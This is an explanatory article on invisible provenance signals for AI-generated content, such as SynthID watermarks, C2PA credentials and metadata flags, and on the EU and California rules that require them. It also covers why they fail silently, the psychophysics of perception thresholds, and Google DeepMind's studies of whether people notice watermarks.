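# Oversight channels that humans cannot perceive and the problem of verifying them

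## What imperceptible oversight channels are and how they work

An imperceptible oversight channel is a signal that helps people track what AI systems make or take in, but is designed to be read by software and go unnoticed by people. The best-known kind is the watermark, a pattern hidden in the content itself, such as in the pixels of a picture, the sound of a recording or the word choice of a text. Another kind is the machine-readable flag, which is stored with or beside the content, such as a metadata field whose value means "made with AI". Several large AI companies now add both to the pictures their products generate, and since August 2026 laws in California and the European Union have required companies to mark AI-generated content.

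People can't check an imperceptible channel by looking at the content, so they depend on a reader, which is software that looks for a watermark or flag and reports a result. A report of "nothing found" is hard to interpret because there may never have been a signal, or something may have broken between the AI system and the reader.

### One image, four links

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks for a picture of a flooded street. The image file carries two signals, as OpenAI explained in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The first is Content Credentials, which are signed metadata about the file's origin in a format from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The second is SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark embedded in the pixels. The user posts the picture on a social network, which shrinks it and removes the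 metadata. Someone else takes a screenshot and sends it to a friend, who has doubts about the picture and uploads it to OpenAI's public verification page. The page finds no Content Credentials, because the screenshot is a new file that never had any. If the watermark has survived the shrinking and the screenshot, the page detects it and reports that the picture came from OpenAI's tools.

An imperceptible oversight channel works only if a mark is inserted, the mark survives transmission, a reader detects it, and someone learns the result. Because all four steps must succeed, even small chances of failure at each step add up quickly. For example, if each step hypothetically succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the message would arrive only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

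Someone can check a piece of content themselves, as the friend did, or a platform can run a reader on every upload and show a label, a visible notice that the reader has found a signal. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) makes the same distinction in its guide to the EU rules between marking, which puts a signal into the content for machines to read, and labelling, which makes the signal's presence known to people.

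### The main types of channel

SynthID is the main example of a watermark. It alters the content slightly, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) distinguishes watermarks that a provider applies to a finished picture from those that the model adds during generation. In both cases the pattern is part of the pixels and is copied along with them. It carries little information, though, and OpenAI tells its users that watermarks generally provide less context than metadata.

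Content Credentials can hold much more, including the tool that created a file, the time of creation, and details of later edits. The company behind the generator signs this record with a private key. A reader checks the signature against the company's public certificate, and the check fails if anyone has tampered with the record. The signature doesn't protect against someone deleting the whole record, which leaves an ordinary picture file like the many others that have no metadata.

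The simplest flag is a plain metadata field. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news media, maintains a property called the digital source type, which has a fixed list of values for how a picture was made. The value for a generative model's output is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". According to IPTC, Meta AI writes its flag into the file's ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put values from the same list in a signed C2PA record. The plain field has no signature, so anyone with a metadata editor can add, change or delete it.

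A robots.txt file carries requests in the other direction, from the public to AI companies. A website's owner puts this short text file at the top level of the site to say which crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) may fetch which pages, and some owners use it to ask AI companies to leave their work alone. Visitors normally never see the file, although anyone can open it by typing its address. A copied article carries no trace of the request, and a crawler's operator decides whether it complies. A separate EU code for general-purpose AI models commits signatories to publishing which crawlers they use and how these treat robots.txt, which Uuk (2026) touches on in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

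Some detectors work without a channel. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) included in a survey of tools launched by summer 2026, analyses statistical traces that video generators leave behind. Nobody put those traces there as a signal, so a tool like this falls outside the definition.

### Why designers hide the signal

The obvious reason to make a watermark imperceptible is to preserve quality. Few people want a logo across a picture they asked for, and OpenAI adds a visible mark to an image only when the user requests one in the prompt. With text, people worry that even a hidden mark might reduce quality, because the watermark works through the choice of words. When Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark the text of its Claude models, some people claimed that watermarking degrades AI writing. Uuk reported that experts rejected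 the claim.

Hiding a signal can also make it harder to remove. An editor can crop out a visible logo, but can't do the same to a pattern spread through the whole picture. The EU code asks for watermarks that are difficult to separate from the content. Invisibility alone gives little protection, since metadata is also invisible and a screenshot removes it. People also try to remove watermarks deliberately, and EBU notes that internet users have built tools they say can remove SynthID.

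Platforms also receive too many uploads for staff to inspect each one, and software can handle a fixed code or a known pattern far more easily than a caption written for people. In July 2026, OpenAI opened its reader to other companies' programs so that those companies could build the check into their products.

### Silent failure

People who cannot perceive the signal also cannot perceive when it is missing. A silent failure, a fault in the channel that gives its users no sign that anything is wrong, can occur at any of the four links.

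A file can lack the hidden signal even before it leaves the generator. OpenAI warns that coverage varies by product, model, export path, file type and creation date. A picture from an unsupported export path looks just like one from a supported path.

Uploading, resizing or converting a file can destroy its metadata, and compression, cropping or added noise can weaken a watermark. EBU cites a Reuters analysis from July 2026 in which Meta's detection tool missed some of Meta's own images after Reuters cropped them. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal.

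A mark can arrive intact but go undetected because the platform's software checks for a different kind. Discussing a March 2026 audit of social media platforms, IPTC observed that LinkedIn checked C2PA records and ignored the plain metadata field, while Instagram appeared to do the opposite. An image from Meta AI could therefore keep its flag on LinkedIn but get no label. Pinterest checked both, but its software could read only the simpler C2PA records that OpenAI writes and missed Google's. In cases like these, the company that writes the mark and the platform that checks for it could each test their own part of the channel and find nothing wrong.

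The last link fails when a platform's software detects a signal but the page displays no notice of it, or when the viewer misunderstands the result. OpenAI's verification page gives no verdict when it finds no signal, because signals can go missing, but a hurried user may still take "no signal" to mean "real photograph".

A reader makes a false negative error when it fails to report a signal that is present, and a false positive error when it reports a signal that is absent. Watermark readers typically compute a score and report a watermark when the score passes a cutoff, so a stricter cutoff gives fewer false positives but more false negatives.

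Both terms apply only to the file the reader receives. If a social network has stripped out the metadata, a reader that reports no metadata is right, even though the channel has failed. An outside observer often cannot tell whether the signal was lost or the reader missed it. EBU staff saw Google's reader miss a photo of a screen showing a Google-made image. The camera may have destroyed the watermark, or the reader may have overlooked one that was still there.

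A correct report from a detector can also mislead people. OpenAI's detector looks for signs that the company's tools have processed a file, and a genuine photograph that someone retouched in ChatGPT could carry those signs. This would not be a false positive, because the signal is present, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the event in the photograph never happened.

### Adoption

OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to images since 2024. On 19 May 2026, it added SynthID, a competitor's watermark, to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. It also opened a preview of its verification page that day. OpenAI extended the watermark to supported audio on 31 July and began expanding its provenance work to text in the EU on 5 October.

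Google's Gemini chatbot, Search and Chrome browser can all check for SynthID watermarks on request, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page. Google is also opening a dedicated SynthID Detector to everyone, after first testing it with journalists and media professionals in 2025. The detector covers content from Google and partners including OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Apple is due to join them.

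Not everyone has joined. Meta marks its content with its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's reader looks for C2PA metadata together with "invisible watermarks" in content from the tools of its parent company, ByteDance. OpenAI's reader recognises only OpenAI's signals. Someone with a picture of unknown origin may therefore have to try several readers, and if none finds a signal, the picture could still come from a generator that none of them covers.

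### The legal duties

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems generating audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that companies that do not comply now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower figure.

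Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest.

The code of practice, which the European Commission published in final form in June 2026, sets out technical measures for meeting the general duty. Its premise is that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements, so signatories apply two layers, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, to images, audio, video and text in file formats that can hold metadata. Free-form text cannot hold metadata, so it gets only the watermark, and very short text is exempt. According to the code, watermarks may be less reliable in text that is only somewhat longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and providers may restrict the watermark reader for such text to verified experts.

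Using both metadata and a watermark is a sensible way to keep images identifiable as they are copied and shared, because a screenshot that removes the metadata may leave the watermark intact. It helps much less with faults that affect both layers. If engineers release a new model and forget to connect it to the marking system, its images will have neither.

Signing the code is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. The Commission regards the code as an adequate means of demonstrating compliance, but under the regulation of July 2026 such codes do not create a presumption of conformity. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities can review.

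California's rules changed within weeks of taking effect. The state passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and an amendment, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), postponed its start from January to August 2026. From 2 August, services with more than a million monthly users had to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible one, and provide a free public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

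On 30 September a new law, SB 1000, changed much of this with immediate effect (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). It removed the million-user threshold, so the duties now apply to almost any publicly accessible generator. The hidden disclosure is still required and must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. It conveys the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. A free "disclosure verification tool" replaces the detection tool and disregards minor changes such as cropping or colour adjustment. Providers no longer have to offer the option of a visible disclosure, so their part of the Californian scheme now depends on a signal that people cannot see.

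Providers must also collect users' feedback on how well the tool works. This seems a weak safeguard against silent failure, since a user whose upload returns "nothing found" rarely knows if the tool missed something.

California law requires providers to offer a free detection tool, though not for text. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires only that the output be detectable, but signatories to the code of practice have agreed to build detectors. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, counted 82 signatories to that part of the code in August 2026. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS also looked for detection tools from thirteen providers large enough to meet California's original threshold, and seven did not appear to have a dedicated public one.

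## Why there is no single threshold of perception

In most experiments, the chance of noticing a signal rises smoothly with the signal's strength, and the "threshold" is a point that the researcher picks on the curve. Where that point falls depends on the task, the person and the circumstances, so a watermark could be imperceptible in one test and fairly easy to notice in another. Early researchers in psychophysics, the experimental study of how physical signals relate to what people perceive, believed that the senses had a fixed limit below which nobody could notice a signal, as the word "imperceptible" still suggests. Their modern successors have abandoned that idea, according to *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* (2008).

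### How researchers measure a threshold

To measure how much contrast a person needs to see a faint striped pattern, a researcher shows the pattern many times at each of several contrast levels, from nearly invisible to obvious. Psychologists call this the method of constant stimuli. The researcher then plots the proportion of correct answers against contrast.

Researchers can simply ask "did you see it?" after each presentation, but the answers depend partly on how readily the person says yes. Many therefore use forced choice, in which the person must pick one of several alternatives. In *Contrast detection and near threshold discrimination in human vision*, Foley and Legge (1981) showed their observers two intervals of a tenth of a second each, 0.6 seconds apart and marked by tones. Only one interval contained the target pattern, and the observer pressed a key to say which. Someone who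 perceives nothing will be right half the time by chance, and a reluctance to say yes can't lower the score.

Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, set out the curve that researchers commonly fit to such data:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

Here ψ is the expected proportion of correct answers at signal strength x, and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is the expected proportion correct with no signal, which is 0.5 when there are two alternatives. The lapse rate λ accounts for errors that people make at any signal strength, for instance because they blinked. In the simplest versions of F, α is the signal strength at which F reaches 0.5, and β sets the slope.

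Suppose F is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−β(x − α))), with a midpoint of 10 units of contrast, a slope of 0.5 and a lapse rate of 2%. The observer then answers correctly 60% of the time at a contrast of 7.3, 75% of the time at 10.2 and 90% of the time at 13.2. Any of these contrasts could serve as the threshold. At a contrast of 5, well below all three, the observer still answers correctly 54% of the time.

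Researchers set the threshold at different points. In an experiment on dim light, described below, it was the energy at which observers reported 60% of the flashes. *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* (2013) used 50% for a similar task, partly because several participants were untrained, and left open which value is right. Solomon (2007), in *Contrast discrimination*, used 62% correct in a choice between four positions, about halfway between guessing and a near-perfect score.

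Lapses can distort the result too. Wichmann and Hill describe an observer who blinks on the last trial of six blocks of 50, at the highest signal strength, and guesses wrong, which lowers the score for that block from 100% to 98%. If the analyst assumes that people never lapse, this one error cuts the estimated slope at the midpoint from 1.045 to 0.560. Allowing for a small lapse rate gives a slope of 1.062. Solomon estimated lapse rates of 0.2% to 9.5% for five observers. The observer with the highest rate had never taken part in a laboratory experiment before and admitted to answering before some trials had ended.

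### When "I saw nothing" reflects caution

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the main modern account of these experiments with the example of a walk on a foggy night. A faint outline and a sound like footsteps may or may not mean that somebody is coming. According to signal detection theory, the brain combines such clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. The number varies even when the street stays the same, because the fog drifts and nerve cells respond differently to identical input. This variation, called noise, means that an empty street sometimes yields stronger evidence than an occupied one.

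In the standard model, the evidence follows a bell curve with average μ_N when there is no signal, and a bell curve of the same width but with a higher average, μ_S, when there is one. The observer's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of the noise:

d′ = (μ_S − μ_N) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of each curve. When d′ is zero the curves coincide and the observer can only guess. As d′ grows, the curves overlap less.

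An observer who has to answer yes or no also needs a criterion, the amount of evidence required for a "yes". With a d′ of 1 and a criterion halfway between the signal and no-signal averages, an observer reports 69% of the signals and also reports a signal on 31% of the trials that have none. If the observer moves the criterion to two standard deviations above the no-signal average, false positives fall to 2%, but the share of signals reported falls to 16%. The observer's sensitivity has not changed, and he or she would still be right 76% of the time in a two-way forced choice.

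*The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors* (Pugh, 2018) describes a mouse that could earn water by leaving its running wheel promptly after a dim flash. The mouse responded to 8% of the weakest flashes, which delivered about a dozen photons (the smallest units of light) to its eye. That figure alone understates the mouse's sensitivity, because it responded on only 1% of the trials that had no flash. Under the standard model, those two rates imply a d′ of about 0.9, enough for 74% correct in a two-way forced choice. The mouse had reason to be cautious, since each trial took a lot of running and a mistake wasted the effort.

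Expectations and costs both shift the criterion. Landy derives the position that gives the best results on average. If the two kinds of error are equally costly, the best criterion, measured in standard deviations above the no-signal average, is

c = d′/2 + ln(odds against a signal) / d′

For an observer with a d′ of 2, which is quite good, the best criterion is 1 if half of all trials contain a signal, and the observer then reports 84% of signals. If only one trial in a hundred contains a signal, the best criterion is about 3.3 and the observer reports only 10% of signals. People who scroll through pictures with no reason to expect a watermark are closer to the second situation, so their failure to report one is weak evidence of what they could see if they tried. Real people don't follow the formula exactly, and Landy notes that they seem to choose criteria poorly when signals are very rare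 or very common.

Schmidt (2015), in *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds*, criticises psychologists who treat a stimulus as invisible on the trials where people said "not seen". A person with a more lenient criterion might have said "seen" on the same evidence. Forced-choice tests can also mislead if researchers treat a score that is not significantly above chance as proof that people saw nothing. Schmidt cites a study that picked, for each participant, the highest contrast at which the score was not significantly above chance, and points out that this allowed scores of 61% to 65%. In a two-way choice, 65% correct corresponds to a d′ of a little over 0.5.

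The problem is probably worse for untrained people. *Are you sure?* (2020), a study of visual detection, notes that they adopt varying criteria when they aren't forced to guess, and predicts that this will raise measured thresholds.

### The dimmest visible light

Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne published the classic experiment on the limits of vision in 1942. Their observers adapted to darkness, then watched for small, brief flashes of blue-green light and reported whether they had seen each one. The researchers defined the threshold as the flash energy at which observers answered "yes" 60% of the time. For their four main observers, it ranged from 54 to 148 photons at the front of the eye. Much of that light never reaches the light-sensitive cells, and Reichardt's *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye* puts the number of photons they absorbed at 5 to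 14 at most. The flash covered several hundred rods, the cells that serve night vision, so any one rod was very unlikely to have absorbed two photons. Hecht and his colleagues concluded that a rod can respond to a single photon.

Flashes from a lamp at the same setting don't all contain the same number of photons. If a setting leads to seven absorbed photons on average, about one flash in six will lead to four or fewer by chance. Hecht and his colleagues attributed most of the inconsistency in a person's answers about whether they saw a flash to this variation in the light, a finding that *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes* (2025) describes as underappreciated. They thought observers differed from each other because some wanted a stronger sensation than others before they said yes.

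Later researchers found that the eye adds noise of its own. Even in complete darkness, each rod in a primate's eye produces a false signal about once every three minutes, and this signal looks just like the response to a photon. Because the retina pools the output of many rods, the observer has to distinguish a few signals from slightly more, and a cautious person will fail to report many real flashes. Pugh explains that Hecht's observers seem to have set a high criterion, to avoid reporting flashes they hadn't "really" seen. When later experimenters varied the criterion, for instance by asking for confidence ratings, people could reliably detect flashes with a third of the classical threshold energy or less.

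Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, went down to the smallest possible flash. Their light source produced photons in pairs. A camera caught one photon of each pair while the other travelled towards the observer's eye, so the researchers could pick out afterwards the trials on which they had sent exactly one. Three men in their twenties took part. Each sat in a lightproof chamber for 35 to 40 minutes and bit on a bar to keep his head still. On every trial he chose which of two one-millisecond intervals had contained the light, said how confident he was, and heard whether he was right.

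Of the 30,767 trials, 2,420 passed the test for a single photon. The men chose correctly on 51.6% of these, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. That result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.0545), but it is significant when combined with a second experiment that used ordinary light averaging one photon per flash (p = 0.014). The men were right on 60% of the trials where they felt most confident (p = 0.001).

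Nobody could have scored much higher than 51.6%. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6% of the photons produced a signal in the retina. An observer who used every signal perfectly and guessed the rest of the time would score 53%. The experiment's weakness is its small size. None of the three men reached a statistically significant score alone, even after up to 20 sessions, so the researchers had to pool the men's answers.

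The same three men also took a conventional test with brighter flashes. According to Pugh, their thresholds at the conventional 75% point averaged 73 photons, which is similar to what other laboratories have found. Yet even a single photon, far below this threshold, had some effect on their answers.

### The case for a true threshold

The psychologist John Swets and his colleagues challenged what is now called high-threshold theory, including in his 1961 article *Is There a Sensory Threshold?* The theory holds that a weak stimulus either crosses a barrier and produces a sensation or leaves no usable trace. It also holds that noise alone never crosses the barrier, so every false positive is a guess.

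Swets worked with Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall on a test to compare high-threshold theory with signal detection theory. The observer sees four intervals, one of which contains a flash, and gives a first and a second choice. If high-threshold theory is right, an observer whose first choice was wrong saw nothing, so the second choice is a guess among the three remaining intervals, with a 33% chance of success. If the evidence comes in degrees, the interval with the flash will often have given the second-strongest evidence. For a d′ of 1, the simplest form of signal detection theory predicts that second choices will be right about 55% of the time after a wrong first choice. As Solomon recounts, second choices were right more often than chance, but this simplest form did not fit the results, so Swets and his colleagues had to assume that stronger signals also bring more noise.

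High-threshold theory's correction for guessing also gives inconsistent results. Its formula is supposed to give the true detection rate by subtracting the false positive rate from the share of signals reported, then dividing the result by one minus the false positive rate. For the imaginary observer with a d′ of 1, it gives a "true" rate of 55% with the neutral criterion and 14% with the cautious one, although the observer's sensitivity is the same. A text from the US National Academies reports that extensive testing led researchers to reject both the theory and the formula. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* (2024) found that estimates for mice based on high-threshold theory shifted with the animals' bias, while those based on signal detection theory did not.

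One reply from defenders of a true threshold is that the second-choice experiment has had mixed results when others repeated it. In one replication that Solomon describes, second choices beat chance for only one of three observers. In Solomon's own experiment, two observers behaved much as Swets had reported, but the third observer's results fitted a high threshold. The third observer was Solomon himself, who admits that he may have made his second choices more or less at random.

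A threshold could also be low, so that noise alone sometimes crosses it. A low-threshold theory can explain false positives without assuming that every weak stimulus leaves a trace. Swets and his colleagues said that their version could fit the second-choice data. Solomon's earlier work agreed, though other models fitted slightly better. Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016) have since returned to low-threshold theory in research on recognition memory, where debate had focused on high thresholds.

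Physiology has not ruled out a threshold either. According to *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* (2024), a key unresolved question is whether some stage of the visual pathway blocks noise by ignoring signals below a minimum number of photons. The paper calls the older psychophysical evidence for the smooth account circumstantial.

*A Truncated-Probit Item Response Model for Estimating Psychophysical Thresholds* (Morey, Rouder and Speckman, 2009) defines a threshold as the greatest amount of stimulation that still leaves performance at the guess rate. The usual S-shaped curves approach the guess rate but never reach it, so anyone who fits them assumes from the start that no such threshold exists. The paper proposes a curve that does reach the guess rate.

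This objection is sound, and more data would not easily settle it. The logistic curve used earlier gives a score of 50.3% at zero contrast, where the true score must be 50%, and telling those two numbers apart would take nearly 100,000 trials. Still, a true threshold would help a watermark designer little, because it would probably lie well below the 60% or 75% points that researchers report, and these arguments give no reason to think it would be the same for everyone.

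### How weak evidence adds up

A signal far below the conventional threshold can still be detectable to someone who gets enough chances. For example, a watermark might be so faint that d′ is 0.2 for a single look. In a two-way forced choice, the observer compares two noisy quantities, and the noise in their difference is √2 times the noise in each. The expected score is therefore Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which comes to 56% when d′ is 0.2. A tester would need more than 300 trials for a score of 56% to be two standard errors above chance, so a check with 50 trials could easily miss the signal.

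When the observer combines independent looks, the signal grows in proportion to the number of looks, but the noise grows only with the square root of that number. With 100 looks, sensitivity therefore rises by a factor of √100 = 10, from 0.2 to 2, and the expected score rises to 92%.

The result in this example depends largely on the looks being independent. When someone looks repeatedly at one picture, the noise from their nervous system changes with each glance, but the clouds and leaves that hide the pattern stay the same. If the picture itself contributed half of the noise variance, 100 looks would raise d′ only to 0.28 and the score to 58%. Seeing the same faint pattern in 100 different pictures is closer to having independent looks. This suggests that a watermark repeated across many images is harder to hide from people than a test on single images would show, provided that people can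 remember and combine what they saw.

### Differences between people

High-frequency hearing provides the clearest evidence of how much people differ. People commonly put the upper limit of human hearing at 20 kilohertz (kHz), or 20,000 vibrations a second. Engineers sometimes choose frequencies near this limit because they assume nobody will notice them, as with the 20 kHz tones used to monitor many public address systems.

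Acoustics Today (2020) reports, from measurements by Rodríguez Valiente and colleagues, that the 5th and 95th percentiles of hearing threshold at 20 kHz are 85 decibels apart among people aged 20 to 29. Decibels are logarithmic, so a listener at the 95th percentile needs about 300 million times as much sound power to hear the tone as one at the 5th. The exact figure is uncertain because the equipment could not measure properly at the extremes of its range.

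Age affects hearing, but it is a poor guide to what any one person can hear. *Ultrasound in air* (Leighton, 2020) uses the same measurements, from 645 people, to compare age groups. The most sensitive 5% of people in their forties can hear a 20 kHz tone at least 20 decibels below the threshold of a typical person in their thirties, which is a hundredth of the power or less. The most sensitive 5% of people aged 5 to 19 can hear the tone 60 decibels below that threshold, at a millionth of the power.

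Some people can also hear sounds above 20 kHz. *Validity of the 1984 Interim Guidelines on Airborne Ultrasound* (2024), from the international radiation protection commission ICNIRP, cites studies in which some people heard tones of at least 28 kHz. A high-frequency tone can be audible if it is loud enough. In a Tokyo restaurant, 31 of 35 volunteers said they could hear a very intense 20 kHz tone from a pest deterrent.

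Leighton also describes a classroom in which some pupils complained of an unpleasant high-pitched sound. The source was a faulty motion sensor for the lights, which was emitting a tone at 18 kHz instead of 40 kHz. About half the class could not hear it, and neither could any of the staff, so a panel made up of staff would not have detected it.

Hearing thresholds vary about three times as much between people at 18 kHz as at 1 kHz. Acoustics Today attributes this partly to the middle and inner ear and partly to the shape of the outer ear and ear canal, which affects short sound waves more than long ones. High-frequency hearing may be an extreme case, so it would be wrong to assume people differ as widely in their ability to see a watermark.

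The visual experiments found smaller differences, but they tested few people. In the 1942 study, the highest threshold was 2.7 times the lowest, or about 4 decibels. Solomon measured the contrast threshold for a small striped pattern that appeared for 0.18 seconds in one of four places. Three observers needed similar contrasts, around 6% to 7% of the display's maximum. Two of them were specialists, including Solomon. Groups this small can easily miss a sensitive minority. If 5% of the population had exceptional sight for such patterns, four people chosen at random would include none of them about 81% of the time.

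### Differences within one person

A person's ability to detect a faint signal also changes from moment to moment, and researchers have measured some of the reasons.

Recent events can affect whether a person detects a stimulus. The men in the single-photon experiment chose correctly 56% of the time when the apparatus had registered another photon in the previous ten seconds, and 51% of the time otherwise. Tinsley and colleagues think an absorbed photon briefly makes the visual system more responsive. The difference between these two averages is only about one and a half standard errors and on its own could be chance, but the researchers found a stronger effect when the delay between photons was about 3.5 seconds.

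Lapses of attention affect scores, and their rate ranged from well under 1% to nearly 10% of trials among Solomon's observers. Scores also depend on whether people know what to look for. An observer who doesn't know has to monitor many possible signs, and noise in any of them can pass for the signal. Foley and Legge reduced this uncertainty by giving observers a glimpse of the pattern at about 2.4 times its threshold contrast. People who have seen an exaggerated version of a watermark should likewise do better than people who have only heard that one exists.

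Adaptation to the surrounding light has the largest measured effect on the threshold. The eye works across a range of about nine orders of magnitude in brightness. Over much of that range, its sensitivity is inversely proportional to the average light level, so when the background becomes ten times brighter, a flash has to be roughly ten times stronger for people to notice it. The single-photon experiment therefore began with more than half an hour in the dark. In Solomon's experiment, a strong pattern already on the screen also made observers less able to notice a small increase in contrast. A watermark may therefore be easier to see in a clear sky than in dense foliage.

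The men in the single-photon experiment trained with brighter flashes for about two hours a day, and typically needed six to eight daily sessions to reach their best performance. They also heard after every answer whether it was right, which helped them stay alert. A test that ended after the first session would have underestimated them. Practice may not help as much with every signal, and it can't make a person hear frequencies to which the ear doesn't respond. But we can't infer from a study of first-time viewers what someone who looks at AI-generated pictures for a living will learn to see.

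Small changes in viewing or listening conditions can have large effects on what a person perceives. Tinsley and colleagues aimed their light about 23 degrees to the side of where the observer was looking, so that it fell on the part of the retina with the most rods. At 20 kHz a sound wave is 1.7 centimetres long, about the size of the folds of the outer ear, so a slight turn of the head can greatly change how much sound enters the ear canal. Leighton reports that even controlled experiments with the same listener are hard to repeat.

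### What a claim of imperceptibility has to specify

A claim that a watermark is imperceptible is a claim about particular people, and a group's average score can hide differences between them. If viewers average 52.5% in a two-way forced choice, all of them may be able to detect the watermark very slightly, or 95% may see nothing while the other 5% see it every time. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to report individual scores and test enough people. A random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 5% of the population, and a sample of 60 still has a 5% chance.

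A claim that a watermark is imperceptible also needs to specify the viewing conditions, such as the screen, its brightness, the viewing distance, the time allowed and the kinds of picture. Whether viewers can zoom in or compare the marked picture with the original also matters. Most people who see a watermarked picture online will never see an unmarked copy, so a side-by-side test is stricter than ordinary use. But it is a fair test for people who have both versions, such as an artist who uploads a photograph for an AI system to edit.

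The threshold also depends on practice. Researchers should therefore report how many examples the viewers had seen before the test, whether they knew what the watermark looked like, and whether they learned after each trial if they had been right.

Finally, the claim needs a rate and a way of measuring it. "Fewer than 10% of viewers reported anything unusual" depends on how cautious the viewers were. A more informative statement would be that no more than 5% of adults can score above 60% in a two-way forced choice, on an ordinary phone at arm's length, after 500 practice trials with feedback. Even then, the other 95% could have a d′ of up to about 0.36, enough for some of them to notice a pattern that recurred across many pictures.

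## Experiments on whether people notice AI watermarks

A watermark's designer has to choose a limit on how noticeable the mark can be, even though psychophysics doesn't provide a fixed one. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind chose the limit for a watermark it had already put into more than ten billion images and video frames. Google DeepMind tested the watermark on two groups, its developers and outside raters.

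### The design problem

SynthID's encoder is a neural network that takes a finished image, x, and returns a marked copy, f(x). The decoder, g, is a network that examines an image and answers +1 for "marked" or −1 for "not marked". Gowal and colleagues state the aim of training as:

minimise E[ℓ(g(f(x)), +1) + ℓ(g(x), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The function ℓ penalizes false negatives and false positives, and E is the average over the images the system may have to handle. The condition at the end limits how much the picture's appearance can change, where d measures how different two images look to a person and ε is the largest difference the designer will accept.

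ε is meant to mark the point at which people start to notice the watermark, but no known measure d captures human vision perfectly, and that point varies with the viewer and the viewing conditions. Choosing ε therefore means deciding which viewers and conditions to design for.

The limit on d prevents the encoder from printing a large code across the picture, so developers have to trade off invisibility, robustness and the amount of data. The watermark has to survive everyday changes such as compression and cropping, so the developers also train the decoder on altered images. A stronger pattern survives more of these changes but is easier to see. Many watermarks also carry a message, for example to identify the model that made the picture, and a longer message is harder to hide and to recover. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image.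 StegaStamp, an academic watermark from 2020, withstands many kinds of editing very well, but it was the most visible of the watermarks that Gowal and colleagues compared.

The trade-off between invisibility and robustness is worse for some images, such as those with plain backgrounds. If a designer weakens the watermark enough to hide it in those images, it becomes less robust in all images. Gowal and colleagues note that leaving certain content unmarked can improve the trade-off significantly. For oversight, that would create a gap, because a watermark reader would find nothing in the unmarked images even when the whole system was working.

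### Google DeepMind's two studies

During development, the SynthID team tested most candidate versions of the watermark on its own members. A team member saw the original and the marked copy side by side, in random order, and tried to pick the marked one, zooming in and out as needed. The team usually aimed for a score of 50% ± 10%, which is close to guessing. They chose many of the images because the watermark was hard to hide in them, or because colleagues who worked on the image generators had given feedback. Over time, the developers became good at recognizing the marks of particular versions. As the marks became fainter, the team added an option to abstain.

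The task was demanding, but the pass mark was fairly generous, because someone who is right 60% of the time can see something, if only faintly. Gowal and colleagues describe the image set as "reasonably small", so the score is imprecise. If a round had 50 comparisons, a team whose true rate was 65% would still score within the target range more than a quarter of the time. Letting people abstain also brings back the problem of caution that forced choice is meant to remove.

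The outside raters had a task closer to ordinary viewing. They saw one image at a time, either marked or unmarked, and looked for visible flaws ("artifacts"). The researchers first showed them examples of flaws caused by watermarks and by image generators. They collected 10,000 ratings for each of the eight watermarks compared, half for marked images and half for unmarked ones. They used 1,000 pictures from Google's Imagen generator, in 25 categories. They also mixed in ten images with obvious flaws, and discarded the ratings of anyone who identified fewer than 70% of these.

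The experiment measured how much more often raters reported flaws in marked images than in unmarked ones. The difference was smallest for SynthID-O, followed by Meta's VideoSeal-1.0, Microsoft's InvisMark and Meta's WAM, and largest for StegaStamp. According to Gowal and colleagues, a difference of five percentage points means that the watermark creates new visible flaws in at least 5% of images. The true share could be higher, because raters overlook some flaws and because a flaw from the watermark doesn't affect the difference if the rater has already found another flaw in the image.

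The size of the difference also depends on how readily raters report a flaw. Under the standard model of signal detection, raters with a d′ of 0.5 would produce a difference of about 20 percentage points with a neutral criterion, but only about 4 with a very cautious one. The ranking of the watermarks is therefore more informative than the figures, since all the raters had the same instructions.

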